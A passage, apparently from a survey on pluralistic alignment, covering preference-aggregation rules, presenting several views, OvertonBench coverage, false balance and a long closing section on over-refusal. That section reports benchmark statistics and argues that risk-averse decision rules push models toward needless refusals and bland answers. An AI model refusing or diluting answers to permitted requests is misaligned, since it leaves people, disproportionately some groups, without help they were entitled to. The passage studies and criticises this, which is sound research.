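| Nash welfare | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Minimum | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Maximizing the average reward favors the first cluster on every prompt. Maximizing Nash welfare favors each cluster on some prompts, which lowers the average reward by only 0.06 and raises the worst-off cluster's reward from −0.58 to 0.58. But Zhong and colleagues add 8.5 to every reward to keep the product of the rewards positive, and they warn that a different constant can change the best policy. If they added 50 instead, maximizing Nash welfare would choose the same policy as maximizing the average.

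Their main experiment tested how well a developer can learn such a policy from comparisons. Each party gave between 150 and 3,000 comparisons, except that half the parties gave twice as many. The method learns features shared by all the parties, keeps a separate reward for each, and judges every policy by the least favorable rewards consistent with the data. It came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than learning each party's reward separately did. Pooling everyone's comparisons left a gap that more data did not close. The experiment searched all 729 possible policies, and an exhaustive search like this is impossible for a language model. Zhong and colleagues also prove error bounds for all three rules, which shrink at the same rate for each rule as the amount of data grows.

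In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), game-playing agents harvested apples, and which version of the agents looked best depended on the measure. In the game Clean Up, the version with the highest total return collected 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The version with the highest Nash welfare scored 270 and collected 1,353 apples, a harvest that was 4% smaller but much more evenly divided. In another game, Commons Harvest, the settings with the highest Nash welfare made the agents equal by cutting production to the level of agents trained by an ordinary method. Nash welfare is never higher when everyone has less, so some agents presumably gained, but the loss in total output was much harder to justify than in Clean Up.

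Leximin is also hard to compute. In *Weighted Fairness in Multi-User Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (2026), rank-weighted rules consistently shared satellite time more equally than the alternatives. Leximin's results varied widely, probably because it ran out of computing time, and they improved when it had 30 minutes to run.

The newest evidence for language models comes from survey questions. APPA trained three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, to match the answers of different countries and demographic groups. It keeps a running average of each group's past reward and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. If two groups have averages of 0.5 and 0.7, the first gets 88% of the weight. The paper reports that this improved the worst-off group's result by 28% at best over plain averaging, and that overall results were better than with the minimum in most configurations.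 The targets were another model's predictions of survey answers, so the test provides little evidence about how people would judge open-ended replies.

APPA returns to a plain average once its fairness index reaches 0.99. The index measures only how similar the groups' rewards are, so it also reaches its maximum when the model serves every group equally badly. An earlier paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), also treats high fairness indices as a point in favor of adaptive weighting. Reporting each group's score beside the index would show whether the gap closed because the worst-off groups' scores rose or the others' fell.

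## Presenting several views when disagreement is high

The rules described so far pick the response with the best score from a list. A developer can also use predicted disagreement earlier, to decide what kind of response the system should write. The system first estimates how much people would disagree about a direct answer. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system switches to another kind of response, such as an overview of the main positions.

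In the ten-annotator table, the scores for the direct answer A have a standard deviation of 3.2. With a threshold of 2 and an overview as the fallback, the system gives the overview, B, which raises the dissenters' score from 1 to 3 and lowers the mean from 7.4 to 6.2. The developer chooses the fallback in advance, so the rule needs no predicted scores for it. However, the rule can't detect when the fallback is worse than the answer it replaces.

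The spread of scores for a single answer is a crude trigger for presenting several views, because length, formatting and mistakes all add to it. If people split over which of two opposing answers is better, and both are equally long and well written, that is probably a better sign that they disagree about the question itself.

### Four alternatives to a direct answer

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Some people might want a broad expansion, some an expansion with exemptions, and others no change. A system that predicts a split like this has several options.

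The system can set out the three positions with the reasons for each. This suits a lasting disagreement about values when the user hasn't said what matters to them.

The system can hedge by, for example, recommending expansion and adding that it could make life harder for people with limited mobility. Hedging is shorter than presenting several views, but it still favors one of them. It also fits some disagreements badly, because a word like "probably" expresses uncertainty about facts, and people who weigh access against quiet streets differently may agree on all the facts.

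The system can ask which consideration the user cares about most. In the ten-annotator table, if the answer revealed the user's group, the system could give A to the group of eight and C, the refusal, to the group of two, for a mean of 8.2. Always giving A has a mean of 7.4, so asking is better on average if the extra turn lowers the mean by less than 0.8 points.

Finally, the system can decline to take a side. It might describe what happened to traffic and trade in cities that tried the policy, and let the user judge. Unlike a refusal, this still gives the user relevant information.

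None of these options satisfies everyone. The two dissenters in the table score the overview at 3 and the refusal at 5. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't explain how to do something won't be content with a response that explains it alongside other options.

### Setting the threshold

Let p be the chance that people really are divided on a question. Giving several views when they aren't is a false alarm, with cost F. Giving one direct answer when they are is a miss, with cost M. Switching has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

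p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the system should switch once p passes 20%. A miss is presumably worse on a question about religion or end-of-life care than on one about a recipe, so the threshold can reasonably differ by topic.

Switching from A to B takes 2 points from each of the eight people in the majority and gives 2 points to each of the two dissenters. The switch breaks even only if a point for a dissenter counts four times as much as a point for a member of the majority.

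A predicted standard deviation is not a probability, and its scale is partly arbitrary if the reward model was trained only on comparisons. To set the threshold for presenting several views, a developer can collect several human judgments on each prompt in a sample and measure how often people disagree at each level of predicted standard deviation.

Errors in estimating disagreement matter as much as the harms being weighed. The table assumes that 240 of 1,000 prompts are contested, matching the 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.65. The table shows roughly how such a detector would perform if its scores followed bell curves of equal width for contested and uncontested prompts, and compares it with a much better detector.

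| Detector | Share of contested prompts to catch | Caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.65 | 80% | 192 | 48 | 469 |
| AUROC 0.65 | 20% | 48 | 192 | 63 |
| AUROC 0.90 | 80% | 192 | 48 | 126 |

If both errors are equally bad, a system that never switches does better than the weaker detector at either setting, because it makes only 240 errors. If a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 661 for the first row, 960 for never switching and 760 for always switching. With detectors as weak as the published ones, a threshold rule makes sense mainly for developers who consider misses much worse than false alarms. Even then, most of the overviews in the first row go to people who would have been happy with a plain answer.

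### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism in AI systems. One is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as correct if people can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority across backgrounds would agree with it. It counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Their window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or synthesizes the whole set.

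A steerably pluralistic system answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a school of philosophy or a set of values. A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of that population would answer yes, the system answers yes 30% of the time.

The ten-annotator table shows how differently these approaches affect users. The calculation assumes that steering gives each user their favorite response, and that matching the population gives every user A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time.

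| Form | Eight annotators | Two annotators | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton (always B) | 7 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Steerable (each user's favorite) | 9 | 5 | 8.2 |
| Distributional (A or C at random) | 8 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Steering is best for both groups here, as long as the system knows what each user wants. Someone must also decide which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. Distributional pluralism is worst for the dissenters, who get the majority's answer four times out of five. It suits simulating a population or piloting a survey, where nobody depends on a single answer.

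Ordinary alignment training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, both before and after such training, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. For Gemma, the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The only exception was GPT-3 on a personality test, where the two versions may not have been a true before-and-after pair.

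A good match to the whole population can hide serious errors about groups. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50% exactly. In another example, 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and zero. The prediction is off by only 0.1 on a standard measure, but it leaves out an answer that 10% of people give.

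### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Several distinct reward functions, each with a weight, can represent disagreement without giving every response a spread. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, propose a test for such a set. For any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer one of them should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. If p̂ is that weight and p* is that share, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when

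average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the starting policy.

Two reward functions are enough to reproduce all three 80–20 votes in the ten-annotator table. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.8, and the other ranks them C, B, A and has a weight of 0.2. The test uses only each function's ranking of the responses, so the arbitrary scale of reward models doesn't affect it.

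The earlier example of polarized and mixed populations showed that very different populations can vote the same way on every pair, so the votes don't determine which functions are right. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any set of functions that matches the votes. They note that a set that matches the votes on pairs may not match how many people would pick a response as the best of three or more.

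They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. This holds even for a single prompt with every vote share known. But an approximate set can be small, since some set of about 1/ε functions always achieves an error of ε. To see why, suppose we draw k annotators at random and use their preferences as the functions. The share of them who prefer a given response has a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. This argument shows that a good small set exists but doesn't give a way to find one, because nobody can observe an annotator's complete preferences.

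Another of their theorems concerns outliers, reward functions that disagree with a randomly chosen annotator far more often than the best single function does. A well-calibrated set can't give extreme outliers much weight, and removing them does limited damage to calibration. Removing outliers is meant to exclude views that nearly everyone would reject, but it can also exclude an ordinary minority. In the ten-annotator table, the function that represents the dissenters disagrees with a random annotator 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the majority's function. If the developer removes any function with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement, only the majority's view is left.

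Halpern and colleagues learn a set of reward models by adding one model at a time. They train the first on the share of annotators who preferred each response, rather than on the majority label. They then measure how far the current set's predictions are from the votes on each pair, train another model on those errors, and readjust the weights of all the models. The method needs several votes per pair but no record of who cast them.

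One study fitted eight reward models, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. On prompts kept out of training, two to four models used together had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six. This comparison assumes that a single model gives an all-or-nothing verdict on each pair of responses. A Bradley-Terry model could match a 60–40 vote by predicting 60%, although a policy trained on it would still favor the majority's choice.

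The reward models in each set also ranked new responses differently from one another, though they differed least on the Reddit summaries. Halpern and colleagues ranked existing text and didn't train a separate policy for each reward function, so nobody has yet judged the answers such policies would give. They suggest three ways to use the policies, which correspond to the three forms of pluralism: show all their answers together or merge them into one, let the user pick a policy, or choose one at random according to the weights. They add that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though relying on these too much makes a system less useful.

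### How many views models cover

Early tests of Overton pluralism didn't ask people whether a response represented them. For example, *Modular Pluralism* (2024) tested a system in which a main model combines comments from several models trained on different communities. For 3,132 situations, it used software to count how many values from an existing list appeared in each response. There is still less evidence on Overton pluralism than on the other two forms. Only four of the 29 studies that Wu and Bodhwani sorted by type tested it.

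*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the most thorough test, OvertonBench. For the benchmark, 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population each answered three of 60 contested questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' responses represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5. A model's score is the average share of viewpoints its responses cover, and a second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

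| Model or reference point | Share of viewpoints covered | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | – |
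| Covering only the largest viewpoint | – | 0.52 |
| Best response from any of the eight | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models scored lower on the weighted measure than a response that satisfied only the largest group on each question. The method found six viewpoints on gun control, and seven models covered none of them. Most differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance, and the ranking changes with the topic. For example, o4-mini scored highest on the 15 political questions but significantly below average on the other 45.

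A score of 1 is not a realistic target, because some viewpoints belong to very few people. About 60 people answered each question, and the method divided the answers to one question into 19 groups. On diversity programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four viewpoints, and given that viewpoint's weight, only one participant must have held it. People also approved of 49% of the statements from other groups, which means many of the groups overlap.

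To score newer models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would rate responses to the political questions. Grok 4 had a coverage score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, so newer models were not consistently better. The predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from using the average of the same person's ratings of other responses. The predictions also overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by about 0.10, a large error when the models' scores are this close.

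Benchmarks from 2026 use text that people had already written. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims, grouped them, and checked which groups a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief, so a system that asks users where they stand may narrow the range of views they see, even when they want a range. Mundada and colleagues agreed to present the results as specific to Reddit after a reviewer pointed out that its users are disproportionately male.

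A response can mention all the concerns people raise without expressing the position that any of them holds. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares model-written reviews with human ones. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a range of different characters, it covered 98% of the topics that people raised. All the models covered considerably fewer of the perspectives, which are combinations of topics that occur together in a person's review.

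### How users respond to balanced answers

An answer that covers more views may not seem fairer to users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' coverage scores on the political questions with an earlier study in which people judged which of two responses was more politically slanted. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The comparison includes only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. Perhaps readers notice a view they dislike more than the views beside it. A bland centrist answer can also seem neutral while representing very few people.

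People may also prefer answers that sound certain. Sorensen and colleagues cite research on this preference and suggest that it could push models trained on human ratings away from Overton pluralism. But in the DARC example described earlier, five raters gave an average score of 7.2 to a description of the debate over a gun-law agency and 5.0 to an answer that took a side. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of hedging and length on perceived bias to future work. Developers have little other evidence for estimating how much harm a false alarm does.

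### OpenAI's rules for contested questions

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

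A 2025 update to OpenAI's Model Spec contained more specific rules on contested questions, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. By default, the model should take an objective point of view. It should also present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, avoid sycophancy, express uncertainty, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. These rules include most of the alternatives to a direct answer, along with a form of steering. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the update as a commitment to the freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

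A rule requiring objectivity doesn't settle which facts and views to include in an answer. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it naive or disingenuous to suggest that "important context" can be separated from controversy. This is a fair criticism of any rule that promises neutrality, but it is still better to choose the context carefully. One way to check the result is to ask people who hold a view whether the answer represents it, as OvertonBench does.

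### When the evidence is one-sided

False balance is the most serious danger of presenting several views. If 20% of annotators reject a well-established fact about vaccines, their low scores produce the same spread as low scores from a 20% minority with different moral values. A rule based only on disagreement would include both groups' views in the answer.

Sorensen and colleagues recognize the problem. Their definitions keep questions with a correct answer outside the window, but count any claim that enough people believe as a reasonable answer. As one remedy, they suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. They note that current models struggle with this, and reviewers of Mundada and colleagues' benchmark note that models are also poor at ranking opinions by popularity. Popularity is a poor guide to truth, so systems have to keep the share of people who hold a view separate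 from the strength of the evidence for it.

A commenter on the forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* proposes separating empirical claims from value judgments instead of giving "both sides". For example, the system should directly answer the empirical question of whether carbon emissions warm the planet, but how much today's taxpayers should give up for future generations is a question of values with several reasonable answers. This suggests checking whether the evidence settles a question before estimating how much people disagree about it. Many questions contain both parts, and people disagree about where to divide them, but separating them at least prevents the clearest cases of false balance.

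Systems can also invent disagreement. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark based on online debates, found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains. They also misread concessions, where a writer grants a point to the other side without changing position. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting two figures:

coverage = supported views in the response / all supported views

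validity = supported views in the response / all views in the response

Suppose people hold four views, and a response lists all four along with four that nobody holds. Its coverage is 100%, but its validity is 50%. Splitting one view into two causes a similar problem, because a system that gives equal space to each view it lists then gives the split view twice as much as each of the others.

### Long and bland answers

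OvertonBench found nearly eight viewpoints per question on average. At 50 words each, an answer covering all of them would run to almost 400 words, which is presumably longer than most users want in reply to a quick question.

Judging by the weighted score, a few views often account for most people, so a system could compromise by presenting the most widely held views and offering to continue. On gun control, o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, but about two thirds of participants held one of those two. This compromise shortens the answer by leaving out the smallest minorities, the people a protective rule is usually meant to help, so it works best when this does them little harm.

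An overview can also be too bland, and making it longer doesn't fix that. Nobody who holds a view would feel that "There are many perspectives on this issue" represents their view. An overview should state each position as its supporters would, including the parts that the other side dislikes. Asking those supporters to rate the overview, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, is a better test than counting the views it mentions.

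### Vague prompts and single actions

Some disagreement disappears once the user says what they meant. Zhang and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the diverging pairs they read to underspecified prompts. If someone asks for "the best laptop", annotators may disagree because some imagine a student and others a video editor. Asking about the user's needs would be better than presenting several views on laptops. A developer can look for such cases by adding the missing detail to a sample of prompts and collecting new judgments. If disagreement falls sharply, the system should ask the user for that detail. Otherwise, clarification won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to choose among the other alternatives.

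Presenting several views is harder when a system has to act, because it often has to choose one action. A chatbot can describe three policies on car-free streets, but an AI agent that manages a city's traffic barriers has to open or close them. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one choice can be useful when a system must act. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that users could steer agents the way they steer chatbots.

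Before acting, an agent can present the options to someone with the authority to choose among them. If nobody is available, it can take a step that is easy to reverse, or wait if a delay would do little harm. Choosing at random, in proportion to how many people prefer each option, gives every group a chance, but the groups that lose may still be seriously harmed. If the agent can't ask, wait or find a middle course, it needs one of the rules that choose a single option, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give the people who object.

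## Over-caution and what it costs

A refusal is nearly always an option, and many of the rules above choose it. In the ten-annotator table, the 10% quantile, maximin and a large enough penalty for disagreement all pick the refusal (C), although eight of the ten annotators like it least. Refusals read much the same whatever the question, so people may give them similar scores, whereas a substantive answer makes claims, each of which can please some readers and offend others.

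With a penalty of k standard deviations, a refusal beats an answer when

answer's mean − refusal's mean < k × (answer's standard deviation − refusal's standard deviation)

The direct answer A has a mean 3.2 higher than the refusal's and a standard deviation 2.8 higher, so the refusal ranks above A once k exceeds about 1.14.

Rules that guard against estimation uncertainty probably also favor refusals. A reward model's training data usually contains many near-identical refusals, so the model can score another one with little uncertainty. The data may contain nothing like a good answer to an unusual question, which would make that answer's score uncertain. A rule that penalizes this uncertainty can rank the refusal higher even if nobody would object to the answer.

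The same arithmetic favors bland answers. Suppose everyone gives a draft the same score, and adding one candid sentence would raise the score by 1 for nine people in ten and lower it by 4 for the tenth. The sentence raises the mean by 0.5 but creates a standard deviation of 1.5, so a rule that maximizes the mean minus k standard deviations leaves it out whenever k is above one third.

### How people rate refusals

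All this assumes that people disagree less about refusals than about answers, which isn't obvious because refusals differ a good deal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate responses to requests that could be innocent or malicious. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with a bare refusal was 3.45 points lower than with a full answer. Explaining the refusal reduced the gap to 2.68, and offering related information instead reduced it to 2.74. A vague answer with no actionable details scored only 1.41 points below a full answer.

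These are averages, and individual people may differ considerably from them. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it. The topic and the user's motive explained almost none, so much of the rest probably came from differences between raters, though some must have come from differences between individual requests.

In the sample of MultiPref preference data that Zhang and colleagues read, annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better four times as often as they disagreed about whether to refuse at all. In one case, the prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. Annotators disagreed about whether it was better to say that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, or to apologize and reject the premise. But people who disagree about which refusal is better may still rate both close to 4.

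People also differ in how much they mind refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people correct answers, false answers and, in most conditions, refusals. Participants with a stronger need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused, but they didn't prefer answers more strongly than other participants did when rating single responses. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), which studies psychologically informed refusals, one of two human annotators gave the lowest or nearly the lowest score to some short refusals that a model judge rated highly.

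The assumption is plausible but shaky. A direct test would be to have many people score a refusal and a full answer to the same prompt, then compare the spread of the two sets of scores. The result matters because a few people who hate refusals can change which answer a low-quantile rule selects. If one of the eight in the ten-annotator table had scored the refusal 2 instead of 4, the 10% quantile rule would select B, the answer with several views.

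The rule's effect depends on the reward model's scores, which may not match people's. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and a GPT-4o judge on the same kinds of response. These often ranked the vague partial answer lowest among the refusal styles, although people disliked it least, and several ranked a bare refusal highest when the user's motive was malicious. A cautious rule built on such a model could choose the kind of refusal that people dislike most.

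### What refusing costs the ten annotators

The table splits the move from the direct answer to the refusal into two steps. The last column shows the weight a point for a dissenter must have, relative to a point for a majority member, for the move to break even.

| Move | Each of the eight | Each of the two | Change in mean | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −2 | +2 | −1.2 | 4 |
| B to C | −3 | +2 | −2.0 | 6 |
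| A to C | −5 | +4 | −3.2 | 5 |

Compared with the direct answer, refusing takes 40 points in total from the majority and gives the dissenters 8. The dissenters get half of that gain in the move from the direct answer to B and half in the move from B to refusal, but the second move takes more from the majority. Someone who weights the dissenters' points five and a half times as heavily as the majority's would choose refusal over the direct answer if those were the only options, but would choose B if it were available.

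Refusals may also do more harm when they are frequent. Nahar and colleagues found that explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were infrequent, but not when they were frequent. Refusing also did not lead people to rate a system's other answers as more accurate. On average, people preferred false answers to refusals, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. The systems in this study refused because they lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons, so the results may not fully apply to safety refusals.

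### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that look harmful and counting how many it refuses. The test sets XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) established this approach. XSTest pairs its safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open-weight models on both sets and two others, and counted harmful answers as well as needless refusals. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench.

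| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and harmful answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave many harmful answers, while Qwen did well on both measures, so refusing more is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Making a given model stricter could still reduce its harmful answers while increasing its over-refusals, which a comparison between different models can't detect. The rates of harmful answers are also less reliable, because the study's two model judges often disagreed about harmful answers but gave very similar results for over-refusal.

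These are small and fairly old models, and newer ones do much better on the same tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. It describes the classic over-refusal sets as close to saturated, which suggests they have little over-refusal left to detect. It records blocks by a provider's safety filter separately from the model's refusals, though both are refusals to the person asking.

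Over-refusal is still common outside text. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests audio models on spoken requests that only seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Every model's average refusal rate fell when the recording came with a written description of the background, so the models had apparently made too little use of the context in the audio.

None of the experiments on risk-averse rules described earlier used an over-refusal benchmark. They measured outcomes such as jailbreaks, helpfulness accuracy and human ratings, so the harm from over-caution under these rules has been argued but not measured. A developer could easily adapt the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues to measure over-refusal, by scoring a good answer and a standard refusal to each of the harmless prompts in XSTest or OR-Bench and counting how often the low quantile ranks the refusal first.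 Repeating this at several quantile levels would show where over-refusal begins.

Even that would miss part of the problem. These benchmarks use prompts that almost everyone would want answered, but decision rules matter most on prompts that divide people. The benchmarks also count refusals, so a diluted answer can score the same as a full one.

General benchmarks are biased toward compliance on contested prompts. On the 21 WildBench prompts where Zhang and colleagues found disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, the benchmark's model judge favored the complying response every time. A developer who relied on such a judge would overestimate the downside of caution on these prompts, because its ratings don't reflect the views of people who would rather the system refused.

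### Who goes without an answer

Needless refusals affect some groups more than others. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An older version, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. The extra refusals brought no visible protection. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.19% of hostile prompts about Jewish people and 0.04% of those about Muslims, although both rates are tiny.

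People who ask about health, sex or the law probably face the same problem, because innocent questions are often worded like harmful ones. Someone asking how many painkillers are safe to take uses nearly the same words as someone planning an overdose. A crude filter can also mistake a tenant's question about when a landlord may enter the flat for a question about burglary.

The loss to people who needed an answer and were refused rarely gets into the data. Annotators mostly judge questions that other people asked, so an annotator who finds a refusal merely dull may give it a 4 when the person who asked would have given it a 1. That person usually doesn't fill in a feedback form and may just leave.

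Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment in two large collections of real conversations, limited to prompts with at least a slight sign of risk. In 7 of the 13 model samples with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message after the first reply. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4, and there was almost none for GPT-4.1-mini. In the other six samples, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

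The experiment shows that some people affected by a refusal leave without sending another message, so a developer who looks only at ratings and complaints will undercount them. But the models are older, and some of the requests deserved refusal, so a user leaving doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. Dissatisfaction doesn't prove it either, since people playing malicious users in Zheng and colleagues' study also preferred full answers.

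### When the harm is grave

The case for caution is strongest where an answer could cause serious, irreversible harm, such as a death. A person who gets a needless refusal, by contrast, can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and a developer can later loosen a system that refuses too much.

We can roughly estimate how likely and how bad a harm must be to justify refusing. In the ten-annotator table, refusing lowers the average score by 3.2 points. If a direct answer has one chance in 10,000 of contributing to a harm the scores leave out, refusing is better only if that harm is worse than 32,000 points. Helping someone build a biological weapon would surely be that bad, but telling a joke that offends someone would not.

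The example also suggests that risk aversion over ratings is the wrong tool for extreme harms. A 1-to-10 scale can't record a loss of 32,000 points. An annotator might give a 1 to both a preachy answer and instructions for a weapon, and a low quantile would treat the two alike. The weapon's victims are also unlikely to be among the annotators. A separate rule about dangerous content, written and tested for that purpose, seems a better safeguard than a cautious setting applied to everything.

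Refusing to answer can be an irreversible mistake. A person who has taken too many painkillers and asks what to do needs an answer immediately. A rule that treats refusal as the safe option relies on the assumption that going without an answer won't harm the person, which may be false.

### Limiting the caution

The most direct remedy is to penalize the refusal for failing to help. With the 10% quantile, A, B and C score 1, 3 and 4, so subtracting more than 1 point from C, the refusal, switches the choice to B. Minimax regret also chooses B, without a separate penalty, because it counts what the majority loses when the system refuses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does something similar in training. On harmless prompts, it averages a reward for helpful answers with a second reward, from GPT-5-mini, for not refusing.

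Penalizing refusals gives up some protection against harmful requests if the penalty is too large or applies to the wrong prompts. Restricting the penalty to harmless prompts avoids this, but someone must decide which prompts are harmless, and contested ones don't fit neatly into either category. A policy can also avoid the penalty by hedging instead of refusing. The same paper includes a five-level scale for grading refusals, whose second level covers answers that hedge or omit key details, so a developer could penalize those answers as well.

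Another remedy is to cap how far a response's mean may fall below the best, then apply the cautious rule to the responses that remain. A cap of 2 points keeps A and B, and the 10% quantile then picks B. A cap in points depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores, but the developer can instead set it as a share of the best response's lead over the refusal. That lead is 3.2 points here, and B's mean is 2.0 points above the refusal's, or about 63% of the lead. Requiring at least half the lead allows B and rules out the refusal, and shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change the result.

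With a cap, the rule protects dissenters only when everyone else loses little by it. If the majority scored B at 5 instead of 7, B's mean would be 4.6 and it would keep only an eighth of the lead. The rule would then return to A, which the two dissenters score at 1. The cap also needs an exception for dangerous content, since a harmful answer that most annotators love has a high mean.

A similar rule chooses the least disputed response among those near the best. If "near the best" is measured by the mean, a margin of 2 points again leaves A and B, and the rule picks B because it has the smaller spread. DARC instead measures it by entropic value, which is already a cautious score, so the refusal can still qualify. Both versions can pick a response that everyone scores 7 over one that half score 7 and half score 9, even though the second is worse for no one. Choosing the near-best response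 with the highest minimum score, and using the mean to break ties, avoids this.

Some caps make over-caution worse. Zou and colleagues propose a cap on the risk premium, which is the gap between a response's mean and its entropic value, and a version that subtracts a weighted premium. Both limit disagreement but not caution. In the ten-annotator table with θ = 1, any cap between 0.1 and 1.6 leaves only the refusal. With the weighted version, the choice moves from B to the refusal once the weight passes about 0.25.

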